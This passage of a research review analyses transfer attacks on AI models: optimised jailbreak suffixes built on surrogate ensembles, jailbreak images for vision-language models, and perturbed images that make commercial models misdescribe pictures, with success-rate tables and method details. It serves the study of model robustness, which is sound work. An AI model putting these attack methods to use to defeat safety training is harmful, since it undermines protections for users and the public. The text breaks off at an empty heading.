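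These trials take most of the computation, and each one runs every surrogate on every request then in use. Adding surrogates therefore slows each step, as it does with images, but with prompts it may also make good steps rarer. If a brighter pixel works better against one image classifier and a darker one against another, the attack can use a value in between, whereas a prompt attack has to choose whole tokens and cannot compromise in this way.

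Language models also differ in their tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. An attacker can add the gradients of two surrogates that share a tokeniser, because each entry corresponds to the same token in both. If the tokenisers differ, the entries refer to different pieces of text and the sum is meaningless. This is a problem only while the attacker is building the suffix. The finished suffix is text that any model can take as input, and Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred to models with quite different tokenisers.

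In practice, this limits how varied the surrogates can be. The four surrogates in the 2023 experiments were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Vicuna and Guanaco, all fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, could not combine Llama 2 with Gemma or Starling, two other open model families, because their tokenisers differ. In the image experiments, one of the largest gains came from adding a surrogate whose architecture differed from the others and resembled the target's, which is the hardest kind to include in a text attack.

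### The 2023 transfer results

Zou and colleagues optimised three suffixes on the same 25 harmful requests. The first two came from separate runs on the two Vicunas, and the third from a run on the Vicunas and Guanacos together. They tested these suffixes on 388 other requests. The commercial targets were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Claude 1 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, and PaLM-2 from Google.

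| Added to the request | Surrogates | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | None | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two suffixes | Two Vicunas | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix | Two Vicunas, two Guanacos | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
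| All three suffixes, joined into one | As above | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Up to four suffixes, tried in turn | As above | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row, which the paper labels "Ensemble", has the highest rate for every target. Here the word means a set of attempts on the target, not a set of surrogates. For each request, the researchers tried the three suffixes and the joined version, and counted a success if any of the four worked. All four came from the same two or four models as the rows above, so the gain comes from making more attempts on each request.

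Repeated attempts are more than enough to explain the gain. If the four suffixes had succeeded on GPT-4 independently of one another, at the rates in the table, at least one would have worked on up to 77% of the requests. The actual figure was 46.9%, presumably because none of the suffixes worked on certain requests.

The PaLM-2 figures involve even more repetition. PaLM-2's responses varied at random, so the researchers sampled eight for each prompt and counted a success if any complied. The 31.7% success rate for the Vicuna suffixes could therefore mean that only 4% of individual responses complied.

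Joining the suffixes doesn't test the number of surrogates either. It raised success on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. According to Zou and colleagues, GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and responded with a request for clarification.

In the paper's table, the better of the two Vicuna suffixes has a success rate of only about 34% on each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The text, however, attributes rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 to attacks built on the two Vicunas, so someone who relied on it would greatly overestimate what one suffix from two surrogates achieved.

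### What the two extra surrogates added

Only the comparison between the two-Vicuna row and the four-model row shows the effect of the surrogates. Adding the Guanacos raised success by 35.0 points on Claude 1, 13.1 on GPT-3.5, 4.4 on PaLM-2 and 1.8 on Claude 2, but lowered it by 5.4 points on GPT-4. The average gain is 9.8 points, or 3.5 without Claude 1.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. With 388 requests, the difference between two rates near 30% has a standard error of about 3.4 points if the two results are independent, so the changes on GPT-4 and PaLM-2 may not be real. The gain on Claude 2 is seven requests.

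A more serious problem is that the four-model row depends on a single suffix, and suffixes from the same procedure can vary widely in success. When Meade and colleagues repeated one of the paper's other experiments, three suffixes built on Llama 2 7B succeeded on that model 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Even the large gain on Claude 1 could therefore be partly luck. However, the Vicuna row reports the better of two suffixes, which slightly favours the smaller ensemble.

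The comparison also can't separate number from diversity, because adding the Guanacos both doubled the ensemble size and introduced different fine-tuning. Nor does it isolate the effect of model size, since both ensembles combined 7B and 13B models. Zou and colleagues report that suffixes built only on Vicuna 7B nearly always worked on larger Vicunas. A small surrogate can therefore be good enough against a closely related model, but this doesn't show whether a larger surrogate would have done better against GPT-4. How ensembles compare at equal compute is as open a question for text as it is for image classifiers.

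Similarity between surrogate and target is another possible explanation. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's responses, so it partly imitates GPT-3.5. Zou and colleagues suggest this may be why the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5, since image attacks often transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independently trained models. The table only partly supports this. The Vicuna suffixes rarely worked on either Claude model, as expected if similarity matters, but they worked as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. However, GPT-4 complied more often without any suffix, so the suffixes added about 33 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 27 on GPT-4.

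Zou and colleagues propose a direct test: train surrogates on the outputs of Claude or GPT-4 and see whether attacks on those models improve. One of their figures shows a similar comparison, in which a suffix built on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on a group of black-box models than suffixes from the other surrogates. But an average over several targets can't show whether Claude in particular became easier to attack.

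The four-model attack also overfitted. Success on the black-box models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, while the loss on the surrogates levelled off. More surrogates might reduce the overfitting, as Dong and colleagues' analogy suggests, but stopping the run earlier would also help and would save computation.

### Targets with preference training

Meade and colleagues rebuilt the attack using Vicuna 7B alone, both Vicunas, or both Vicunas and two Guanacos as surrogates. They built three suffixes for each ensemble and tested them on 13 open models. To isolate the effect of the suffix, they subtracted the success rate of the same requests without it. They had another language model judge whether each response was harmful, whereas they describe the earlier metric as a search for typical refusal phrases.

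Transfer was inconsistent. Two of the three ensembles had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and the Vicuna-only ensembles had some on Guanaco 7B, but OpenChat 3.5 was resistant. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B, the suffixes did not raise the attack success rate on average. The test was also lenient, because it used the same requests that Meade and colleagues had used to build the suffixes.

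These three resistant models have all had preference training, which steers a model towards responses that people or another model have judged better. Vicuna, Guanaco and several of the other targets learned mainly by imitating example responses. A model trained by imitation can appear equally safe when given plain requests. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on responses from Llama 2 Chat, and it gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests across five test sets, compared with 1.0% for Starling. Yet suffixes optimised directly on the fine-tuned model reached high success rates within a few steps, while Starling was much harder to attack. A target's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists an optimised suffix.

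Meade and colleagues tried six surrogates that had themselves had preference training, individually and in three pairs (Gemma 2B with 7B, Llama 2 Chat 7B with 13B, and two versions of Starling 7B). None of the nine surrogate sets produced suffixes that transferred consistently. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 Chat 7B failed on the 13B version and vice versa, whereas suffixes transferred easily among Vicuna models. Pairing the two Llama sizes didn't solve the problem either.

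The attack often failed even on the surrogates. Two of the three suffixes built on the Llama 2 pair produced no harmful responses from either model in the pair. Suffixes built on Llama 2 Chat 13B alone raised the success rate on that model by only 4 points on average. In the terms of the theory section, the loss on the surrogates was still high, so overfitting wasn't the main obstacle. Adding surrogates can't correct a high loss, and it may make the search harder because each replacement has to suit more models.

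Meade and colleagues tested suffixes from 21 sets of source models, and almost none transferred to Llama 2 7B Chat or the Starling model. Sixteen of these sets contained a single model, four contained two, and one contained four. The results are therefore strong evidence that suffixes optimised on small ensembles don't reliably transfer to preference-trained models, but they provide little evidence about larger ones. Success could stay near zero up to four surrogates and begin to rise at eight or sixteen. No published study of text attacks appears to have tested a range of ensemble sizes like that in the 64-surrogate image experiment.

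Meade and colleagues don't think their results contradict the 2023 paper. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and some of the results on open models, but found little transfer to GPT-4. They also warn that OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime. Zou and colleagues had told the companies about the attack before publishing, and expected their published examples to stop working.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a good attack. For each open target, Zou and colleagues reported the best of three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three. The best result is relevant to security because an attacker who can test several suffixes on the target needs only one that works. The average better measures whether adding surrogates reliably improves the method. Meade and colleagues tested only one attack algorithm and limited each search to 24 hours, and they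 don't claim that transferable suffixes for preference-trained models are impossible.

### Better objectives on one surrogate

Later work suggests that the search objective was a bigger limitation than the number of surrogates. *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) changed that objective and optimised each suffix on a single model. Against GPT-3.5, suffixes from Vicuna succeeded 54% of the time on average, and the best reached 90%. Suffixes from Llama averaged 43%, with a best of 87%. A response counted as a success if it contained no refusal phrase, and a stricter combination of automated judges gave similar or slightly higher rates.

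By comparison, the 2023 attack reached 34.3% with two surrogates and 47.4% with four. The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, so this comparison is only approximate. The best of many suffixes from one surrogate beat the average suffix by 36 points for Vicuna and 44 for Llama, a much larger gain than adding the Guanacos had brought. But an attacker can find the best suffix only by trying many on the target, so this is no longer a pure transfer attack.

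Zhou and colleagues measured all of this success without GPT-3.5's default system prompt, a one-sentence instruction to be helpful. When they included it, transfer fell to zero for both their attack and the 2023 one. Because the system prompt can have such a large effect, we can't learn much about surrogates by comparing two studies that handle it differently.

They also tested both attacks on models from the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families, and neither attack transferred successfully on any of their sets of requests. They suggest differences in safety training, architecture or training data might explain this, but didn't test these explanations. Because they built each suffix on one model, the failure doesn't show that an ensemble would also have failed.

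*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from SEA's developers, provides the most detailed results for a single surrogate. They argue that the 2023 objective is too strict because it penalises responses that comply in different words, and their version relaxes this requirement. They built suffixes or prefixes on Llama 3 8B or Llama 2 7B, ran each experiment three times, and tested the results on 200 requests. The "original" columns below are for a slightly improved version of the 2023 attack.

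| Target | Llama 3 surrogate, original | Llama 3 surrogate, relaxed | Llama 2 surrogate, original | Llama 2 surrogate, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% | 18.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% | 25.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% | 57.3% | 80.2% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% | 32.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
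| The other Llama model | 2.2% | 21.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| Average | 18.4% | 50.3% | 20.5% | 49.9% |

With the Llama 3 surrogate, the relaxed objective raised average transfer success by 32 percentage points without adding a model. Average success rose from 30% to 77% on the four weaker targets (Vicuna, Qwen2, GPT-3.5 and Yi) and from 3% to 15% on the three stronger ones (Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-4). Yang and colleagues say that transfer to strong models remains a significant challenge.

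The relaxed objective also raised success on the Llama 3 surrogate itself, from 31.5% to 85.2%, which supports the view that much of the earlier failure came from the search rather than from too few surrogates. But the attack works only 13.5% of the time on GPT-4, so it clearly also depends on something the two models don't share. A more varied ensemble might then help. However, the 2023 method couldn't simply combine even Llama 2 and Llama 3, because they use different tokenisers.

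A heavily safety-trained surrogate may be more useful than a weak one, provided that the attack can succeed on it at all. Both Llama models have had extensive safety training, and attacks built on them transferred well to models with weaker defences, whereas suffixes optimised on Vicuna had no effect on Llama 2 in Meade and colleagues' tests. The studies used different objectives, so this evidence isn't conclusive, but the pattern resembles Djilani and Ghamizi's finding that robust image classifiers are better surrogates for robust targets.

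These tests don't measure how well the newest models resist ensemble attacks. The GPT-4 version in the table dates from November 2023, and OpenAI has since released several generations of models. Commercial systems may also add filters around the model. Zou and colleagues thought one such filter lowered their success on Claude, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for improbable stretches of text can still detect their attack.

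A model on which optimised suffixes transfer poorly may still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues note that prompts written by people or by other language models usually transfer better than those from gradient searches. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the rephrased requests worked.

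## Jailbreak images optimised on several vision-language models

The largest study of jailbreak images found almost no transfer, although varied ensembles should be easier to attack with an image than with a text suffix. An attacker can adjust pixels gradually and add up gradients from models with different tokenisers, which removes two of the obstacles to text attacks.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open vision-language models. They mainly used Prismatic, a suite of models that differ in known ways, and added 18 of their own. In each model, a vision encoder such as CLIP turns the image into vectors, a small network called the connector (or projector) translates these into the language model's input space, and the language model writes the answer.

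The attack uses the same kind of loss as Zou and colleagues, but optimises an image instead of a suffix. It searches for one image that makes harmful answers to many requests more probable on every surrogate at once. The image can be anything, so there is no perturbation budget.

The group measured success in two ways. The first was the loss on requests not used to build the image, which is quick to compute but misses harmful answers that differ from the expected wording. The second was a rating by the language model Claude 3 Opus, from 1 for a safe answer to 5 for one that would really help someone do harm. The group averaged these ratings and rescaled them to run from 0% to 100%, so a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that 87.5% of attacks succeeded.

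### Ensembles of eight

Schaeffer and colleagues first optimised images against 30 models, one model at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised on within about 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. It had little or no effect on any other model, including those with the same vision encoder or language model.

They then built three ensembles of eight models and optimised one image on each. Each image worked on all eight members of its ensemble and on no model outside it. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss, and running the attack for much longer didn't help.

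The optimisation therefore succeeded, unlike in the text attacks on Llama 2, where the loss on the surrogates stayed high. This is extreme overfitting. An unrestricted image can apparently jailbreak eight models without exploiting anything they share with a ninth. In Yao and colleagues' bound, this corresponds to high ensemble complexity. The group tested no more than eight surrogates, so a larger ensemble might still have worked, but with image classifiers the gains were already visible at that size.

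Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same lack of transfer with a surrogate of a different design, Chameleon-7B, which has no connector and converts images into tokens like those for text. Images optimised on it produced no harmful answers from the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a connector, the images raised the success rate from 8.8% to 10.0%, or one more request out of 80. The best text suffix from the same surrogate reached a 41.3% success rate on LLaVA-1.6.

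Converting an image into tokens blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues trained two smooth approximations of that step. Images built with one of them never succeeded even on the unmodified Chameleon-7B, so their failure elsewhere is weak evidence that such attacks don't transfer. Images built with the other worked on the unmodified model for 47.5% of requests but still didn't transfer. All of these attacks used a single surrogate.

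### Near-copies of the target

Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for conditions that should make transfer easier. They took four models with the same vision encoder, language model and initial connector weights. One was trained on a single dataset, and the other three on that dataset plus additional data. An image optimised against the first model raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model.

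Transfer also weakened as the target's training continued. The group optimised an image against a model after one pass through its training data, then tested the image on later checkpoints of that model. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

The jailbreak image had no effect on a model that started from weights identical to the attacked model's but was trained slightly differently. The attacked model's connector and language model were trained together from the start. The other model was trained in two stages, first the connector alone and then both components together.

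The final experiment built ensembles from nine near-copies: the original model, four checkpoints from longer training, three models trained with extra data, and the two-stage model. Each served in turn as the target. The images were optimised on one of the other models, on two chosen for their closeness to the target, or on all eight.

For every target except the two-stage model, transfer improved from one surrogate to two and again from two to eight. With eight, the scores were close to the highest the attack achieved on any model. The gain from two to eight is good evidence that the number of surrogates matters. The group had already picked the models closest to the target for the pair, and the six added surrogates were generally less like it, so closeness can't explain the improvement. The added variety may have contributed, though.

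Even images optimised on eight surrogates had no effect on the two-stage model. Adding surrogates therefore helped only when they closely resembled the target, and sharing its architecture and initial weights was not enough.

In the earlier correlation formula, near-copies add little because averaging can't remove their shared errors. They help more here because the target is a near-copy too. Features that the surrogates share are mostly features of the target as well, so an attack that exploits them will transfer. Averaging only has to remove the differences between individual copies, and eight copies do that better than one. The same thing happened when Gubri and colleagues used 15 ResNet-50s to attack another ResNet-50.

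An attacker will rarely have eight near-copies of a company's secret model. This is more plausible when the company has fine-tuned a public model whose checkpoints and variants anyone can download.

### Why the images fail to transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest as one explanation that an image gives the attack too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens has at most about 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of two million. If so, attacking eight models doesn't constrain the search enough to find an image that also works on other models, and the attack needs restrictions on the image itself.

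The large number of possible images must combine with something specific to vision-language models to make jailbreak images transfer poorly. A 224 by 224 image with a budget of 8/255 still has up to about 10 to the power of 185,000 possible versions, and such images do transfer between classifiers.

The two-stage result suggests that transfer depends on the connector. Training the connector alone first amounts to giving it different initial weights for the joint training, and that was enough to stop transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, generalises this into the hypothesis that attacks on a model's input can transfer but attacks on its internal representations usually can't, because each model represents the same input in its own way.

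Their proof considers two networks that give the same output for every input but have differently rotated internal representations. Any change to the input affects both equally. Now suppose that an attacker instead adds a vector δ to the first network's representation and then adds the same δ to the second's. If w is the first network's vector of output weights and Q is the rotation, the effects are:

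first network: w · δ        second network: w · Qδ

The most effective δ of a given length points along w. If the rotation is random, Qδ points in an unrelated direction, so the effect on the second network is as likely to hurt the attacker as to help. For a representation with H dimensions, this effect is typically 1/√H the size of the effect on the first network. With 4,096 dimensions, which is common in language models with 7 billion parameters, that is about 1.6%.

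Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on language models by optimising vectors that they inserted directly in place of text. The vectors mostly failed on independently developed models but transferred consistently among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model that differed only in fine-tuning. Cosine similarity between internal representations averaged above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for independent models. These figures give a rough measure of "highly similar" models, a term the 2024 study did not define.

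They also built text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models and tested each on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed every time on one new model and never on another. There were signs that suffixes transferred better between models that shared a language model. Jailbreak images had failed to transfer within the same suite, and because text suffixes worked on some of its models, unusually robust targets can't explain that failure.

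Applying the hypothesis to images requires an extra step, because pixels are an input too. Gupta and colleagues argue that, for a language model with an attached vision encoder, text is the real input and an image acts more like a change to the model's internal state. To support this, they show that no two of the models they compared had similar image vectors just after the connector. When they optimised those vectors directly, bypassing the encoder and connector, the attack transferred. The experiment helps diagnose the problem but isn't a practical attack, because someone who can only upload an image can't insert vectors after the target's connector.

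The proof doesn't explain why the jailbreak images fail to transfer. Two models that compute the same function would respond identically to the same image, however different their connectors, but these models respond differently. The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why images that only change a model's description of a picture transfer more readily, or why transfer fails with Chameleon, which has no connector. Gupta and colleagues suggest that Chameleon models also represent images differently from one another, but they didn't test this.

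Their experiments give little information about ensemble size. They attacked one, three, five or seven image classifiers with the same architecture, and the number made no apparent difference, whether they changed the input or an internal layer. But the input attacks worked almost as well on new classifiers as on the attacked ones, so extra surrogates could have helped only a little.

*FORCE* (2025) instead attributes poor transfer to the optimisation. It found that jailbreak images sit in sharp minima, where a slight change to the pixels or to the model's weights ruins the attack, and that they rely on features specific to one model. The finding about sharp minima resembles the argument of Zheng and colleagues that flat minima transfer better. It is also compatible with the connector explanation, since a different connector could introduce the kind of change that ruins such an attack.

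### Later reports of transfer

Schaeffer and colleagues question an earlier report of transferable jailbreak images, though they don't claim that such images are impossible. In that report, Niu and colleagues described transfer from an ensemble of three versions of MiniGPT-4. They counted any answer, even nonsense, as a success if it lacked a standard refusal phrase, and they gave no success rates without the image. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the showcased requests to the target model without any image, it gave almost the same answer as the one reported with the image.

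Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report more convincing results in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*. They built one image on a single surrogate, Qwen2-VL 7B, and did measure success without the image. Unlike the 2024 attack, theirs restricts the image to patterns that survive small transformations, rewards answers with the right meaning instead of exact wording, and adds an instruction to the text of each request. The table separates some of these effects on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

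| Model | No attack | Added instruction only | Instruction and unrestricted image | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (the surrogate) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the instruction accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three targets, the instruction alone succeeded 4% of the time on average, adding the unrestricted image raised this to 13%, and the full attack reached 46%. So the image does transfer, and most of its effect depends on the restrictions. This supports a version of the freedom argument, in which the kind of image matters more than the number of possible images. The full attack also scored higher on a separate measure of how specific and convincing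 the answers were, so its successes weren't just nonsense that avoided a refusal.

Success was lower on three small commercial models, averaging 32% with the attack and 20% without it. Cui and colleagues had removed the most harmful requests from that test.

Jailbreak images built on the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL were tested on Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. Unlike the classifier results, this suggests that a larger surrogate may help, although two surrogates from one family can't establish a trend. Images built on LLaVA-1.6, which often complies with harmful requests even without an attack, transferred less well.

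*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates on newer models. Images built on Qwen3-VL 8B succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5 8B and 78.6% on Gemma 3 12B, where plain text requests succeeded about 5% of the time. The reported rates were 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the method trains small helper classifiers on each target's responses, so it isn't a pure transfer attack. It also tailors its images to one request, whereas the 2024 study and Cui and colleagues wanted one image to work for many requests.

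A baseline in the same paper challenges the 2024 result more directly. Zhang and colleagues reran the attack from *FORCE*, which doesn't use the helper classifiers. It reached 66.1% on InternVL and 74.6% on Gemma from the same single surrogate, so knowledge of the target seems to have added little. The comparison didn't include an ordinary image as a control, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the optimised pixels.

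Cui and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the belief that transfer requires several surrogates. It shows that a better objective can achieve transfer where eight surrogates could not. But they didn't try their attack with several surrogates, and the 2024 ensembles used an objective that transfers poorly even from one model. More surrogates might well help once the image is restricted, as they did for near-copies of the target.

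## Tests on commercial and open vision-language models

Images that make a vision-language model describe them incorrectly transfer much better than jailbreak images do. In a typical test, the attacker slightly alters a photograph of a dog, asks a commercial model to describe it, and succeeds if the description mentions a cat. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to refuse. These tests measure how robust a model's vision is, so a high success rate is not evidence that an image can defeat safety training.

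An attacker who wants a photograph described as a cat only has to make it resemble a cat to the target's vision encoder. Encoders trained on different data all learn to tell cats from dogs, so cat-like features added to the image may work on many of them. A jailbreak image has to make the language model write text it would otherwise refuse to write, and there may be no shared visual feature that does this. This difference would explain why three surrogates can be enough for misdescription while ensembles of eight vision-language models failed to produce a transferable jailbreak, but none of the experiments below tests the explanation.

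### Classifiers as surrogates

Chuan Liu and colleagues tested the images they had built on up to 64 ImageNet classifiers on three open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 7B, DeepSeek-VL 7B and Phi-3-vision. The target class was again cat, car, ship, deer or bird. ASR followed the same log-linear law as on classifiers, but the lines differed more.

In the formula ASR = α log T + C, C was similar for all three models, and small ensembles rarely fooled any of them. The slope α varied widely, so a larger ensemble helped much more against some models than others. Success also depended on the target label. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training data represent some objects, such as deer, less well than others, such as cats.

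All three models were harder to fool than the classifiers, which Liu and colleagues attribute to training on both images and text. But the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers, so they resembled the classifier targets more than they resembled these models. The discrepancy, in Zheng and colleagues' terms, was probably larger for these models. The test was also stricter, because an attack counted as a failure if the model's description mentioned noise or poor image quality.

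Phi-3-vision was the most robust of the three, although it has about 4 billion parameters and the others have 7 billion. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that larger models are more robust. But the three models come from different developers and differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question.

### Twelve CLIP encoders

The group then replaced the classifiers with CLIP encoders, which are closer to the vision encoders in many vision-language models. The attacker supplies a picture of the target object instead of a label. Each surrogate encodes the photograph and the target picture as vectors, and the attack alters the photograph to increase the similarity between the two vectors, averaged over the ensemble.

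The 12 encoders in the full ensemble were 11 vision transformers and one ConvNeXt. Seven were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B, so the ensemble is probably equivalent to fewer than 12 independent models.

Liu and colleagues measured success in two ways, both of which use GPT-4 to judge the target's description of the altered image:

- The strict measure requires the description to state that the target object is present. It also counts the attack as a failure if the description mentions noise, low quality or signs of editing.
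- The lenient measure requires only that the description mention the target object.

At a budget of 8/255, the lenient measure gave rates about 10 points higher. Under the strict measure, ASR again rose log-linearly with the number of encoders and exceeded 30% for most target objects. The next table uses the lenient measure with all 12 encoders. Its figures are averages over the five target objects, calculated from the June 2025 version of the paper.

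| Target model | ASR at 8/255 | ASR at 16/255 | Lowest and highest object at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 85.6% | 52%, 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 85.8% | 55%, 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.0% | 73.2% | 42%, 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.6% | 77.8% | 50%, 92% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 46.8% | 84.2% | 53%, 95% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 57.8% | 86.4% | 54%, 98% |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open) | 38.0% | 79.2% | 48%, 88% |
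| Pixtral Large (open) | 38.8% | 77.6% | 49%, 88% |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B (open) | 43.6% | 83.8% | 52%, 96% |

Doubling the perturbation budget raised ASR by 38 points on average. Going from one encoder to twelve takes about 3.6 doublings, and twelve encoders reached an average ASR of 43% at 8/255. Even if a single encoder had never succeeded, each doubling of the ensemble would have added an average of about 12 points at most. Doubling the budget therefore raised ASR at least three times as much as doubling the ensemble, so results from studies with different budgets are a poor basis for comparing their surrogates.

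The lenient measure would count a description like "a dog with the faint outline of a cat" as a success, and neither measure requires the original object to disappear. Some photographs may also have counted as successes without being altered, since dozens of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are birds. Liu and colleagues give no rates for unaltered photographs, but the low success of small ensembles in the classifier experiment suggests such cases are uncommon.

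The paper's main claims have changed between versions. The June 2025 version reports success rates over 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo and over 80% on the other commercial models, but its table supports this only for some objects. Excluding "car", the hardest object for every model, raises the average from 86% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 73% to 81% for Claude. The higher averages would fit both claims.

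The abstract of the December 2025 version claims over 80% and stresses the resilience of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower figure is compatible with the June table, but the statement about Claude is harder to reconcile with it, because Claude was only about five points below Gemini 1.5 Pro at the larger budget and was easier to fool than Gemini at the smaller one. The June figures for Claude therefore need particular caution.

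### Three encoders and a better attack

Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on large-scale experiments rather than intricate algorithms for a few surrogates. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence against this advice in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. They report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 with M-Attack, a method that uses three CLIP encoders and a simple change to the attack.

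The study began with images that had failed to fool commercial models. The perturbations in these images were spread almost evenly and had little recognisable detail. The target models often noticed that something was wrong, but described the image as "blurry" or "abstract" instead of naming the attacker's object.

At each step, M-Attack therefore takes a random crop covering at least half of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and adjusts the perturbation to bring the crop's vector closer to the target picture's. Successive crops differ but overlap. The perturbation has to resemble the target in many partial views, so a pattern that only works when an encoder processes the whole image is not enough.

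The table compares M-Attack with earlier methods at a perturbation budget of 16/255. AttackVLM matches whole images using one encoder. SSA-CWA is the algorithm that Chuan Liu's group ran on 12 encoders, but the table uses the ensemble from the paper that introduced SSA-CWA. AnyAttack trains a network to generate perturbations.

| Attack | Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
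| AttackVLM | One CLIP encoder, best of three tried | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| SSA-CWA | Its original ensemble | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | Its original ensemble | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | Three CLIP encoders | 95% | 78% | 29% |

M-Attack also succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4.5 and 94% against o1, but only 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering were about as easy to fool as their ordinary counterparts. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning involves only text, while both kinds of model have similar vision components.

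The perturbation budget again had a large effect. On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate was 26% at 4/255, 82% at 8/255 and 95% at 16/255. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was 1%, 5% and 29%.

#### How much came from the ensemble

In M-Attack's ablation tests, replacing the three-encoder ensemble with a single encoder reduced success by 40%. If that reduction applies to GPT-4o, about 55% of attacks would still have worked with one encoder, whether the 40% is in percentage points or relative to the original rate. AttackVLM, which also uses one encoder but doesn't crop, had a 2% success rate. This rough comparison suggests that the change in method added over 50 percentage points and the two extra encoders added about 40.

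The developers also report that combining cropping with the ensemble improved the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains. When the attack used the ensemble but matched whole images, most attempts failed. Whole-image matching brought the altered image's vector closest to the target picture's but transferred worst, a clear case of overfitting. Without cropping, three surrogates were not enough to prevent it, much as averaging more classifiers had limited benefit until the attack could handle gradient conflict.

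The 40% also can't be attributed to the number of encoders alone. The three encoders divide the image into patches of different sizes, and one encoder is much larger than the others and was trained on different data. Li, Zhao and colleagues say that the encoders with small patches contribute fine detail and the one with large patches contributes overall structure. If so, three encoders with the same patch size might help less.

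Both studies tested SSA-CWA, so its results allow a comparison of ensemble sizes with the algorithm held fixed. It succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o with its original ensemble, while Chuan Liu's group reported 86% with 12 CLIP encoders at the same budget. The studies also differed in their targets and scoring. Liu's group aimed for five common objects and counted any mention of them, whereas M-Attack's developers used a different target picture for each photograph and required a similar description overall. The difference in scoring can't explain most of the gap, because SSA-CWA's rate rose only to 11% when M-Attack's developers counted any match with a list of keywords for the target picture. The choice of targets and encoders might explain it. If the encoders alone did, the gain from better surrogates would be almost as large as M-Attack's gain from a better method.

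A better experiment would run M-Attack on three, six and 12 encoders with the same targets and measure. It would also show whether cropping changes the slope of the log-linear law or only raises the whole line.

#### What counts as success

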